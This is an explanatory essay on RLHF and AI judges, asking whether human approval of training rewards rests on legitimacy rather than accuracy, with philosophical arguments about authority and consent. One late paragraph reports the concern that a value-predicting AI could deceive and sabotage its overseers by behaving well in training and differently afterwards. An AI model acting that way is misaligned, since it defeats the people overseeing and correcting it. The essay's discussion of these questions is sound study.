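# Keeping human approval in AI training rewards for legitimacy rather than accuracy

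## What does it mean to keep human approval in a reward for legitimacy?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect judgements about which of several answers is better, rather than writing down in full what a good answer looks like. They then train the model towards answers that would be judged favourably, and the score that training increases is called the reward. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the judgements, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another AI system does.

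AI judges cost less than people and work faster. On some questions of taste and value, they also match a stated standard, such as the verdict of a large panel, more closely than a single human rater does. Even so, a developer might keep people in the process because those who live with a system's answers may have a claim to decide how it answers, however well a machine would decide for them. Legitimacy, in this sense, is the moral entitlement to decide for others, which is different from the ability to decide well.

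### From judgements to a reward

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the simplest form of RLHF in four steps:

1. Human raters compare or rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters judged the same outputs, the developer aggregates their answers, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a separate model that learns from these comparisons to give any new output a score.
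4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the "policy") so that its outputs score higher.

The fitting step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning paired contests into a ranking. Each reply gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance. If 60 of 100 raters chose A, the best fit to that pair puts A about 0.41 above B; if 90 chose A, the gap is about 2.2. Taking a majority vote first removes this difference, because both pairs then enter the fit as the same win for A. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

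A rater judges a few samples, and a model fitted to her judgements predicts ratings for text that nobody has rated. She therefore never approves the answers that users eventually read.

An AI judge can replace people at the comparison step without changes to the rest of the pipeline. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, a language model scores each reply from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and those scores determine the preferred and rejected replies used for training. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, already used a language model to rank outputs by written principles that people had chosen. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formally defines an AI label as biased whenever the judge's probability of preferring one reply differs from the probability that people would prefer it. That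 definition treats human preference as the standard to match, though other standards are available.

### Two replies to a grieving user

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died three weeks ago and she cannot bring herself to empty his flat. The model drafts two replies. Reply A acknowledges how heavy this must be and asks what he was like, but gives no advice. Reply B offers one sentence of sympathy, then suggests starting with a single drawer, asking a friend along, and ringing a local bereavement group. Which reply is better?

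Anyone can check part of this comparison. If the bereavement group does not exist, reply B contains an error, whatever a rater feels about its tone. The rest is an evaluative task, meaning that people judge the result by taste or value and nothing outside their judgement settles which answer is right. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement alone does not make a question evaluative, since people also disagree about plain facts.

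Cao and colleagues split such a judgement into perception (which reply is warmer, which is more specific) and prioritisation (how much warmth or specificity should count). They had seven people judge 21 pairs of replies on which AI judges had split. Any two people agreed 92.8% of the time about the individual qualities but only 57.6% of the time about which reply was better, where chance would give 50%. Because the sample is small and the researchers deliberately chose disputed cases, the figures show that this pattern occurs among people but not how common it is. The pattern fits the case of the grieving user well. Nearly everyone would probably call reply A warmer and reply B more practical, but they would disagree about whether she needs warmth or practical help tonight.

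The instructions given to raters may not help either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else. Two raters who choose different responses may therefore have used different criteria.

### What "more reliable" can mean

Accuracy on an evaluative task can only mean agreement with a standard someone has specified. Researchers use, or could use, the majority view of a large panel, the verdict of experts, or what people would say after proper consideration. These standards can favor different replies in the same pair.

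The panel is the easiest to collect. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an AI judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. This 16-point gap overstates the judge's lead, because a majority's choice varies less than one person's. On average 65.2% of the raters sided with the majority, and two people who each do so independently at that rate will agree with each other only about 55% of the time (0.652² + 0.348²). It is fairer to compare 72.0% with 65.2%, although the 65.2% is slightly inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Another check avoids this problem by removing one person at a time. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the removed person did, so on this evidence the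 judge's lead is real.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the same idea into a formal test. They leave out each annotator in turn and check whether the AI judge or the missing person agrees better with the rest. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a discount in the judge's favor that reflects how much more people cost. GPT-4o passed on ratings of emotional support for queer youth, where it beat three of four experts. On a set of chatbot comparisons, which look more like ordinary RLHF data, none of the six models beat any expert in the main experiment. These models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the judges of 2026. The passes also need careful reading, because the discount with experts was 0.2, which let a judge trail an expert slightly and still win. At discounts below 0.05,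 the four models they examined failed on every dataset but one.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with discrete answers, the best possible judge on their test always returns the panel's majority vote. Being more reliable than a rater, in this sense, means predicting the raters' answers better.

Results on the same kind of task differ when experts do the rating. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal trouble and another offers support. This is about as close to the case of the grieving user as published work comes. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters agree completely. The median was 0.60 between the AI judge and the experts, 0.58 among the experts themselves, and 0.33 between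 crowdworkers and the experts. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 measures, often because they credited the supporter's apparent good intentions.

In one of their datasets, however, the people who had sought support had rated the replies themselves. The crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than the experts did on six of nine measures, with medians of 0.33 and 0.11 respectively. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the support-seekers' ratings and the crowdworkers', which would produce agreement without any shared insight. They may be right, but a judge that is called reliable because it agrees with experts is reliable by the standards of people who study comfort, and the person who needed comforting might disagree. A similar difficulty arises with fiction. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects earlier studies in which average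 readers rated AI-written texts above human ones and literary experts did the reverse, although the studies also differed in which human writers they used.

A considered verdict is harder to obtain than a quick rating, which people may not stand by when they reconsider it. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority's harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) failed to notice when the experimenters swapped their choices for the opposite ones. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to get steadier answers by having a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what matters in a given situation, then asking them which of two values was the wiser guide to it. To show that an AI judge is more reliable by this standard, a developer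 would need reflective answers about the same replies the judge compares, not just a high score against quick ratings.

AI judges do not get tired, but their consistency is not a substitute for human approval. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every dimension of a literature review, including dimensions on which they matched experts poorly, probably because both favored polished writing. The AI advantage also does not extend to every concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one language model can convey a concept to another, and found limits for concepts tied to identity and social groups, including "comic voice". People agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts where the models had these limits. Any claim that an AI judge is more reliable should therefore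 be made for a specific task.

Developers can also move a judge from one standard to another. Cao and colleagues kept 21 AI judges and their perceptions unchanged and refitted only how much each quality counted, using reference labels for the target data. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. For the grieving user, this would mean changing the weight of warmth against practical help until the judge's choices fit the labels, so whoever supplies the labels also determines the weights.

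### Evidence and standing

A developer may consult a person because her verdict indicates something: what most people prefer, or which reply comforts better. This is the evidence role. Or the developer may consult her because she has standing to decide, whether or not her verdict matches any other standard. This is the authority role. Coyne's shorthand is that evidence counts because of what a rater says, and authority because of who she is. (He adds a role in which raters merely extend the designers' own judgement.)

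As AI judges improve, human approval becomes less useful as evidence of what the panel prefers. Suppose a rater matches the panel's majority 65% of the time and an AI judge matches it 72% of the time, their errors are independent, and both replies are equally likely to be preferred beforehand. If the judge and the rater both choose reply A, the probability that the panel prefers A is 83%, up from 72% on the judge's choice alone. If they disagree, the judge is still more likely to be right, at 58%. If the judge's accuracy rises to 95%, the rater's agreement raises the probability only to 97%, and when she disagrees, the judge is right 91% of the time. Her verdict keeps some value as evidence until the judge is perfect, but soon too little to justify paying for it.

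Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make this argument in political science in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 published studies under the same written rules, and recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. They conclude that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding on annotation quality alone". Their task is classification rather than a judgment of taste, but the reasoning applies to any rater whose job is to supply evidence, though only to the quality of that evidence.

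Standing, a person's claim to have a say, does not depend on accuracy. If the grieving user says that she does not want advice tonight, she is stating her own wishes, not predicting what most bereaved people want. She would have the same reason for having a say if an AI judge improved from 72% to 99%. Whether that reason outweighs a better decision is a question for theories of legitimacy. A paid rater who has never met her does not necessarily share her standing, and Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority just by holding the job.

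Public opinion alone cannot settle whether a process is legitimate. In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, 89% of participants thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. This result measures perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide, and people can be wrong about whether a process deserves that belief.

### Rating, veto and ratification

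People can enter the process at several points, which give them quite different amounts of power. A rating goes into the reward alongside other ratings, from people or AI. If a person makes one of 10,000 equally weighted comparisons, her preference for reply A over reply B contributes one part in 10,000, so she influences the result but doesn't control it.

A veto is the power to block a verdict without choosing its replacement. If the AI judge prefers reply B to reply A, a reviewer can keep that verdict out of the reward, but her objection does not make A the winner. The developer then has to drop the pair or get a new judgement. Reviewers can only block verdicts they see, so a veto over individual verdicts either requires a lot of reading or covers only a sample.

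Ratification is a required decision to accept or reject something before it takes effect. People can vote before the first comparison on a principle for the judge to apply, such as "comfort before advice, unless the user asks for advice", or they can accept or reject the finished model after training. One decision then covers every reply to every grieving user, including replies nobody has imagined. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant that Coyne discusses, a group chosen to be representative selects the principles, which gives its members more say than a yes-or-no vote would.

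A reviewer can hold any of these powers because her judgments are evidence of which reply is better, or because she has standing to decide. If she vetoes the judge's preference for reply B because the bereavement group it mentions does not exist, she is doing quality control, and the developer can stop using her reviews once the judge makes fewer such mistakes than she does. If she holds the veto because she represents the people who will receive these replies, the judge's improvement is no reason to take it away.

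## Why should a less accurate judge have the final say?

A reviewer who holds a veto because of her standing will sometimes use it to block a verdict that was right by the developer's own standard. The case for letting her do so has four steps:

1. Being a better judge of a question does not by itself entitle anyone to decide it for other people.
2. Whoever sets the reward for a widely used model has power over the people who use it.
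3. Power of that kind needs a justification: the consent of the people under it, reasons they could all accept, or authorisation by a democratic process.
4. Human approval can provide such a justification, and the accuracy of an AI judge cannot.

Philosophers have long argued about whether knowledge entitles anyone to rule, nearly always with governments in mind. The claims about rewards and human approval are newer and weaker.

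### Being right and being in charge

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. It calls commands legitimate when the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Knowing best doesn't establish either authority or legitimacy. Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

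In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), part of an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund says that the question is not rhetorical and that some bosses are legitimate. He rejects "because I know best" as an answer unless that claim is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The views of people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule, don't qualify, but many mistaken views do. He argues that even if Catholic doctrine were true, the state could not use it to justify coercing atheists. In Cato Unbound (2006), he applies the same reasoning to extra votes for economists, saying that a reader who trusts economists must still admit that other reasonable citizens might not.

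An AI judge's expertise would pass this test on some questions. No reasonable person objects to letting the more reliable checker decide whether the bereavement group in reply B exists. But many reasonable people could doubt that the judge knows how people should be comforted, however well it scores against a panel.

Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that defending democracy by general acceptability is nearly circular. He has a point about counting heads, and Estlund partly agrees. Estlund notes that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since it gives everyone the same influence, which is none. People want a vote because they expect voters' views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

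His own theory, epistemic proceduralism, therefore keeps a role for accuracy. In this theory, democratic laws bind people because the procedure that produces them is better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view. He models this on the jury trial. If a trial is properly conducted, the jailer is bound by the verdict even when it is wrong, but he would not be if juries convicted at random.

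On Estlund's theory, a human panel that chose replies no better than a coin flip would have no claim to the final say. A panel that was better than chance but less accurate than the AI judge would keep its claim, provided that reasonable people could reject the judge. If they could not, the theory would favour the judge. Estlund's argument therefore supports human approval only where people can reasonably dispute that the judge is superior.

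### Who has power over whom?

An argument about governments does not automatically apply to rewards, because nobody has to obey a chatbot. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, try to extend the argument beyond governments by defining power broadly, as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. On this definition, the firms and engineers who design an automated system have power over the people it affects. One of their examples is COMPAS, which gave American judges risk scores for deciding whether to detain people before trial. The software gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state.

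A reward fits the definition, though the stakes are usually lower. A brusque counsellor affects only her own clients, but if training favours replies like B, many bereaved people will get one sentence of sympathy followed by a plan, and none of them will have taken part in the choice.

The definition may be too broad, however. Someone who writes a best-selling guide to bereavement also makes decisions alone that affect thousands of readers, but nobody thinks she needs a mandate, because readers can put the book down. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) uses a narrower idea, coercion, which means restricting people's freedom to act as they wish. For example, an AI assistant's refusal to buy meat is coercive if everyone has to shop through that assistant, but not if users can easily shop another way.

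Steingrüber and Baum treat the AI as only the means of coercion, so the person coercing is whoever chose the assistant's constraints. Likewise, when a developer replaces human raters with an AI judge, the developer keeps the power, because it picked the judge, the principles the judge applies and the labels used to calibrate it. The dispute over the final say is therefore between the developer and everyone else.

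By the narrower test, the grieving user is hardly under anyone's power as long as she can open a rival chatbot or call a friend. That would change if a health service offered bereavement support only through one model, or if developers had trained every rival on the same judge's verdicts. How much justification a reward needs therefore depends heavily on what else people can use.

### What would make the power legitimate?

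Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, separate three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone uses power, and expertise helps people use it well and for good ends, but none of these explains why a particular person should hold it. They point out that you might manage a friend's money far better than he does and still have no right to take over his bank account. They find that several well-known works on automated decisions confuse these questions, including work that treats inaccurate prediction as a threat to legitimacy. If accuracy conferred legitimacy, a firm could earn the right to decide for people just by improving its software.

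They are equally wary of public acceptance. The public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their scandals broke. People also question an institution less readily as it becomes part of daily life, so surveys may be least informative about the systems people rely on most.

Exercising illegitimate power can still be permissible, all things considered. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime was right to enforce laws against murder although it had no right to rule. By the same reasoning, a developer might be justified in relying on an AI judge before anyone had authorised it, if it prevented serious harm that human raters missed, but people could still object to the lack of authorisation.

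They then examine three possible sources of legitimacy, with mixed results.

Consent has to be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that an automated system is involved, and many could not understand it if they did. They may also have no reasonable alternative, especially if they are already poor or marginalised. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can work for less consequential systems but is inappropriate where the stakes are high. Estlund adds a reason not to infer consent from use. Locke held that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, but then they could consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of asking for consent. Someone who opens a chatbot without ever having heard of reward models would likewise be consenting without realising it.

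Estlund thinks authority sometimes doesn't require actual consent, if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent. For example, citizens would be wrong to refuse consent to a working justice system. But a user does nothing wrong by refusing to let a company decide how she is comforted, so the developer can't claim authority over her on this basis.

**Public reason**, an idea associated with John Rawls, requires those in power to justify the basic terms of that power with reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant it for constitutional fundamentals, and Stone and Mittelstadt think it cannot settle matters of detail, such as how many false alarms to accept when predicting who will reoffend. They allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups whose members already share many beliefs, such as a profession. Shared reasons could rule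 out a chatbot that mocks the bereaved, but they could not settle how much sympathy a chatbot should express before giving advice.

**Democratic authorisation** gives people equal influence over a decision, so it can work even where they will never agree. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about it, though they do not want millions of users voting on technical questions. Existing legislatures and regulators could instead set limits for experts to work within, with elections and appeals to keep representatives in check. Similarly, Parliament authorises insurers and forbids discrimination but does not set each premium. A process that falls somewhat short of equal influence can still confer some legitimacy.

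Their proposal would let the public decide who may set a reward and within what limits, but it gives no particular reason to have a person compare reply A with reply B. A legislature could authorise an AI judge just as it authorises an insurer's pricing formula, and that would satisfy their argument without any human rater.

### The gap left by moral uncertainty

Steingrüber and Baum explain the demand for a public say differently. A proof that comfort should come before advice would justify a developer's rule without a vote. But reasonable people disagree about such questions, about whether they have a single right answer, and about how to find it. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill this gap in the justification politically, by giving everyone affected a say. The rival approach, which Steingrüber and Baum call epistocratic, relies on moral theories or experts.

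RLHF and constitutional AI are techniques for putting values into a model, and either can be used whether experts or the public choose those values. A developer could hire only moral philosophers as raters for RLHF, or hold a public vote on the constitution, so human ratings alone do not make a reward democratic.

One defense of democratic control is that it gives better results. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The group may need to be very large. If 1,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority has only about a 73% chance of being right, though Estlund uses this example and calls the majority very likely to be right. With 10,000 voters, the chance is about 98%. Steingrüber and Baum note that experts could use the theorem too, and that it assumes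 a correct answer exists. Whether one exists is among the things in dispute on an evaluative task.

The alternative is to defend democratic control whatever its results, on the ground that it prevents illegitimate coercion. Anyone who takes this line, they argue, must establish four claims:

1. *A developer can coerce users through an AI's constraints.* As with the assistant that will not buy meat, this depends on whether users can go elsewhere.
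2. *Such coercion would be unjustified.* It is awkward to be uncertain about morality in general and confident that coercion is wrong. Supporters may reply that people are surer of some moral claims than of others.
3. *A democratic process would justify it.* The process needs rules, such as equal votes, and some people may reasonably reject those too. If it adopts only what everyone accepts, the result may be too thin to guide a model.
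4. *An expert-led approach could not prevent it.* But experts could support a market with several differently aligned models, so that nobody is stuck with one.

Experts could also respond to moral uncertainty with a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend. It weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a developer thinks a view that puts comfort first is 60% likely to be correct and a view that puts practical help first is 40% likely. Reply A scores 10 on the first view and 2 on the second, while reply B scores 6 and 10. Reply A's expected score is 6.8 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) and reply B's is 7.6 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10), so under the rule the developer chooses B, despite thinking the comfort-first view more likely to be correct. This is a principled way to choose without certainty or a vote. But somebody has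 to set the probabilities and scores, and people who disagree about comfort and advice will probably disagree about those numbers too.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that either approach may be insufficient alone. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input on selected questions, and preventing any one AI or set of values from becoming unavoidable. They divide a moral decision into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and combining them, and different people could handle different steps. For the grieving user, an AI judge might assess how warm and how practical each reply is, while people decide how much each quality should count. Cao and colleagues' small experiment suggests that people disagree most about these weights.

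### The case for the better judge

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority exists to serve the people under it. An authority is normally legitimate over someone if following its directives would help her act on the reasons she already has better than deciding for herself would. A hiker who wants to get down the mountain alive should do what the guide tells her, whether or not she chose the guide.

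The grieving user has reasons too. Perhaps the lease on her flat ends in a month and she is not sleeping. If replies chosen by an AI judge would help her more than replies chosen by people, Raz's test seems to favour the judge. Insisting on human approval would then mean giving her worse help for the sake of a principle about who decides. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) report in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that the philosopher Sune Holm takes a similar view of medical referrals, holding that accuracy and fairness fully account for an algorithm's legitimacy there.

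This argument is probably right about many referrals, where doctors can later find out whether the patient was ill. It is less convincing for the choice between replies A and B, because a judge can predict what most raters prefer without knowing what this woman has reason to do. In later work, Raz added a second condition, that acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. How to mourn one's father seems like something to decide for oneself. That counts against the AI judge, but equally against a stranger paid to rate the reply.

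Wielinga and Buijsman object more generally to judging a procedure only by its results. They argue that developers should listen to the people a system affects because that is part of treating them as equals. In one experiment they cite, by Lee and colleagues (2019), groups could discuss and change how an algorithm had divided goods among them. Members then rated the process as fairer, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was hard to improve. The finding also concerns only perceived legitimacy.

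Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for wider participation. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that create injustice. He also thinks it produces moral oversights of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the call. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

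Stone and Mittelstadt read Himmelreich as arguing that there is nothing to legitimate, because AI mostly enters systems that are already coercive or does not make their coercion more pervasive. They answer that automation can bring in a new decision-maker or change what an old one can do, as with Northpointe, and that a new relation of power needs its own justification. They largely agree with him about duplication, since they too want to work through existing institutions. On injustice, they defend democratic authorisation only as a way to equalise power and promise nothing about outcomes. Himmelreich's point about resources is harder to dismiss, because people who spend thousands of hours rating the tone of chatbot replies could have spent that time on something that matters more to them.

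Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, worry more about what people would approve. They cite surveys in which large populations accept corporal punishment, bribery or the rejection of gay people, and argue that training on aggregated preferences would reproduce such views. They think developers should instead train for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They distinguish the legitimacy of the process that produces a norm from the quality of the norm itself.

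That distinction is sound, and Estlund would accept it, since he holds that a legitimate procedure can produce an unjust law. But it also means that a rule's author isn't entitled to impose it just because it is good. Kazeev and Phan also leave more to human disagreement than their title suggests. Their fixed limits cover matters that developers can check against something other than approval. Where no such benchmark exists, as with direct versus indirect communication, they want AI to adapt to people's differing values. The choice between comforting the grieving user and advising her is one of these cases.

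Their argument is strongest when people would approve something false. If most raters preferred a reply that told the grieving user a comforting lie about inheritance law, their approval would not make the lie acceptable.

### Consent and accountability

Consent and accountability are different reasons for keeping a human in the process, though people often give them together. Consent concerns who agreed to an exercise of power, while accountability concerns who must explain it afterwards and can face sanctions for it. A user can knowingly agree to a service whose owner never has to explain anything, and a regulator can fine a company whose power nobody agreed to.

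The chatbot can easily get the grieving user's consent by asking whether she would like suggestions or would rather just talk. Her answer is informed enough, she can change her mind a minute later, and little is at stake if she chooses badly. There is also more reason to let her answer settle the matter than a stranger's rating or an AI judge's verdict. (Whether a system could skip the question by predicting her answer is a separate problem.) Accountability adds little here unless something goes wrong. A slightly brisk reply doesn't call for a formal complaints process, but if the chatbot sends her to a fraudulent counselling service, she needs to be able to complain to someone who has to respond.

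Suppose another user asks whether the country should legalise assisted dying. Reply C sets out the main arguments on each side and leaves the conclusion to him. Reply D covers the same arguments and concludes in favour of legalisation. If 60% of a panel support legalisation and prefer D for that reason, a judge that matches the panel's majority 95% of the time will almost always choose D. A more accurate judge, by this standard, more reliably favours replies that take the majority's side.

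Individual consent does not solve this problem. The user may be happy with reply D, but he cannot consent for people who have never used the chatbot and would live under the new law, such as disabled people who fear pressure to die or terminally ill people who want the choice. Shared public reasons might support a rule that the model should present serious positions fairly, but they would not fully settle which positions are serious. Democratic authorisation could make such a rule more legitimate, but a governing majority has an obvious interest in how voters hear the arguments. Any authority it had over the reward would need limits that it could not remove by itself.

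Accountability matters much more in this case. Someone should have to explain publicly why training favours C or D, and a regulator or court should be able to impose a penalty if the explanation is false or the practice unlawful. An AI judge can generate an explanation, but it cannot pay a fine or lose its job. The developer's executives can, whether the ratings came from people or from a machine. Accountability therefore requires a responsible person with the power to change the standard, and that person need not have rated a single reply. (Whether a paid rater could ever fill the role is doubtful, since she usually has no such power.)

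An AI judge might even make the responsible person easier to hold to account. An auditor could give the judge hundreds of pairs like C and D, reverse the political side that each reply favours, and check whether its preference depends on the quality of the argument or on its conclusion. The auditor could not easily run that test on thousands of human raters who had moved on to other work.

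## If an AI can predict people's approval, is their actual approval still needed?

If a chatbot could predict well enough whether the grieving user wants suggestions, it could act on the prediction without asking her. Likewise, a developer could replace the people who approve a reward with a model that predicts whether they would approve it.

### A committee that never meets

In *Human AI complementarity*, a blog post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that developers should combine human and AI judgements because people and AI systems have different weaknesses. They expected that people would need to keep confirming that AI systems act on human values, since those values keep changing. They also claimed, more strongly, that on human values people are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans (including AI)". A paper with the same title, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues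 (2025), tests a combination of human and AI judgements on fact-checking rather than on values.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answer when asked about it. They may even prefer the verdict of a non-human process. He argued that people can't always be right about their values, because they sometimes say they were wrong about them.

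The researchers replied that "accuracy" might have been a misleading word. They meant that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get. Something is a human value only if humans hold it, and an action that no human would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, cannot be in line with human values.

Steiner accepted this version, but it proves less than the original. Human values can depend entirely on people without anyone having to consult people each time, just as a woman's shoe size depends on her feet but her sister may know it without measuring them. The phrase about the best conditions weakens the claim further, because it refers to what people would endorse if they had time, information and good incentives, and an actual committee rarely has all three.

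In an example of human input from Bridgers and colleagues, carefully chosen people deliberate on a series of questions, and an AI turns their answers into a draft constitution and shows how it would apply in different scenarios. The people criticise the draft and the AI revises it, pointing out where their criticisms contradict what they said earlier. Bridgers and colleagues argued that however capable AI becomes, people must ultimately judge whether the constitution is reasonable.

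Steiner answered that a committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system, which a good enough AI can predict. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say about the proposal at that time and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. He added that real committees are easier to manipulate than one that exists only inside the AI's decision procedure.

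### Answers that depend on bad predictions

Bridgers and colleagues rightly argued that people would have to check the accuracy of the AI's predictions, but checking a sample would be enough. If a developer convened real committees on 59 randomly chosen proposals and the AI had predicted every verdict correctly, the developer could be 95% confident that the AI's error rate was below 5%. With 299 proposals, all predicted correctly, the limit would fall to 1%. No committee would have to meet on the remaining proposals, provided that they resembled the sample. Bridgers and colleagues accepted that human input could decrease if the checks went well.

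They also said that checking would have to continue, because values change. Steiner's imagined predictor takes the time as an input, so in principle it could follow such changes, but this would be difficult. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of end-of-life care in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A developer would therefore need to repeat the checks, more often where opinion changes quickly, although better predictions would still reduce the number of meetings.

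They also worried that an AI that could predict people's values perfectly might still deceive and sabotage its overseers, for instance by behaving well in training and differently once it recognised that training was over. This is a good reason not to let the AI report on its own committee unsupervised, but it concerns reliability, and it would no longer apply if developers could verify that the AI was reporting its prediction honestly.

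Sampura Research, a nonprofit that researchers behind this agenda founded after leaving DeepMind, expects people to have strengths that complement those of AI "for many years to come". If that forecast is right, the case for checking, updating and guarding against deception will hold for years. But a forecast about what AI can do doesn't establish who is entitled to decide.

The researchers were also hesitant about "AI paternalism", in which everyone assumes that the AI knows best and ignores human disagreement, though they allowed that safety might sometimes require it. This objection to Steiner's committee becomes serious when real people say no and the model predicts that they would have said yes. Otherwise it seems not to apply, because his AI would obey the committee's predicted feedback, including any objections.

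### Actual, hypothetical and predicted consent

Actual consent is an act, such as signing, voting or saying yes, that permits other people to do things they had no right to do before. Hypothetical consent is a claim that a person would agree under stated conditions, such as being calm and well informed. Predicted consent is an estimate of what she would say if asked.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized theories built on hypothetical contracts, arguing that such a contract is no contract at all. The same is true of a predicted contract. If a bank's software predicts with 99% confidence that you would accept a loan at 6%, you do not owe the bank anything, and you still would not if the confidence were 100%.

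If a bank could bind you to a loan because its software perfectly predicted that you would agree, you would lose control over whether to refuse. Now, you can hold out for a 5% rate until you sign, or refuse for no reason at all. A perfect predictor would foresee this, so a bank that honoured every predicted refusal would leave you with exactly the loans you would have taken anyway. But you would depend on the bank to keep running the software and acting on its predictions. The power to refuse would belong to the bank, even if the bank never misused it.

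In small matters, people often rely on predictions of each other's approval. A flatmate who takes some milk because she knows you won't mind has done nothing wrong, mainly because little is at stake and you can tell her to stop. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly guesses that a grieving user wants to talk spares her a tiresome question. If it guesses wrong, her answer still overrides the prediction.

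People keep their authority only if their actual answer overrides the AI's prediction when the two conflict, however accurate the model is on average. Prediction then merely saves them time. Steiner wants AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement, which means treating some of what they say as noise. That is sensible for working out what people value, since somebody has to decide which of two contradictory answers to believe, but it does not follow that a developer may treat a refusal as noise.

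### Patients who cannot answer

People in medicine have debated this question for years. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when key decisions are due. A surrogate, usually a relative, then tries to decide as the patient would have, a standard ethicists call substituted judgement.

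Surrogates often guess wrong about which treatments patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

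Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both would probably have been less accurate across all the scenarios, because these were easier than the rest. Still, if relatives have a special claim to decide, it cannot rest on accuracy alone. Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether the decision itself or who makes it matters more, and left the answer open.

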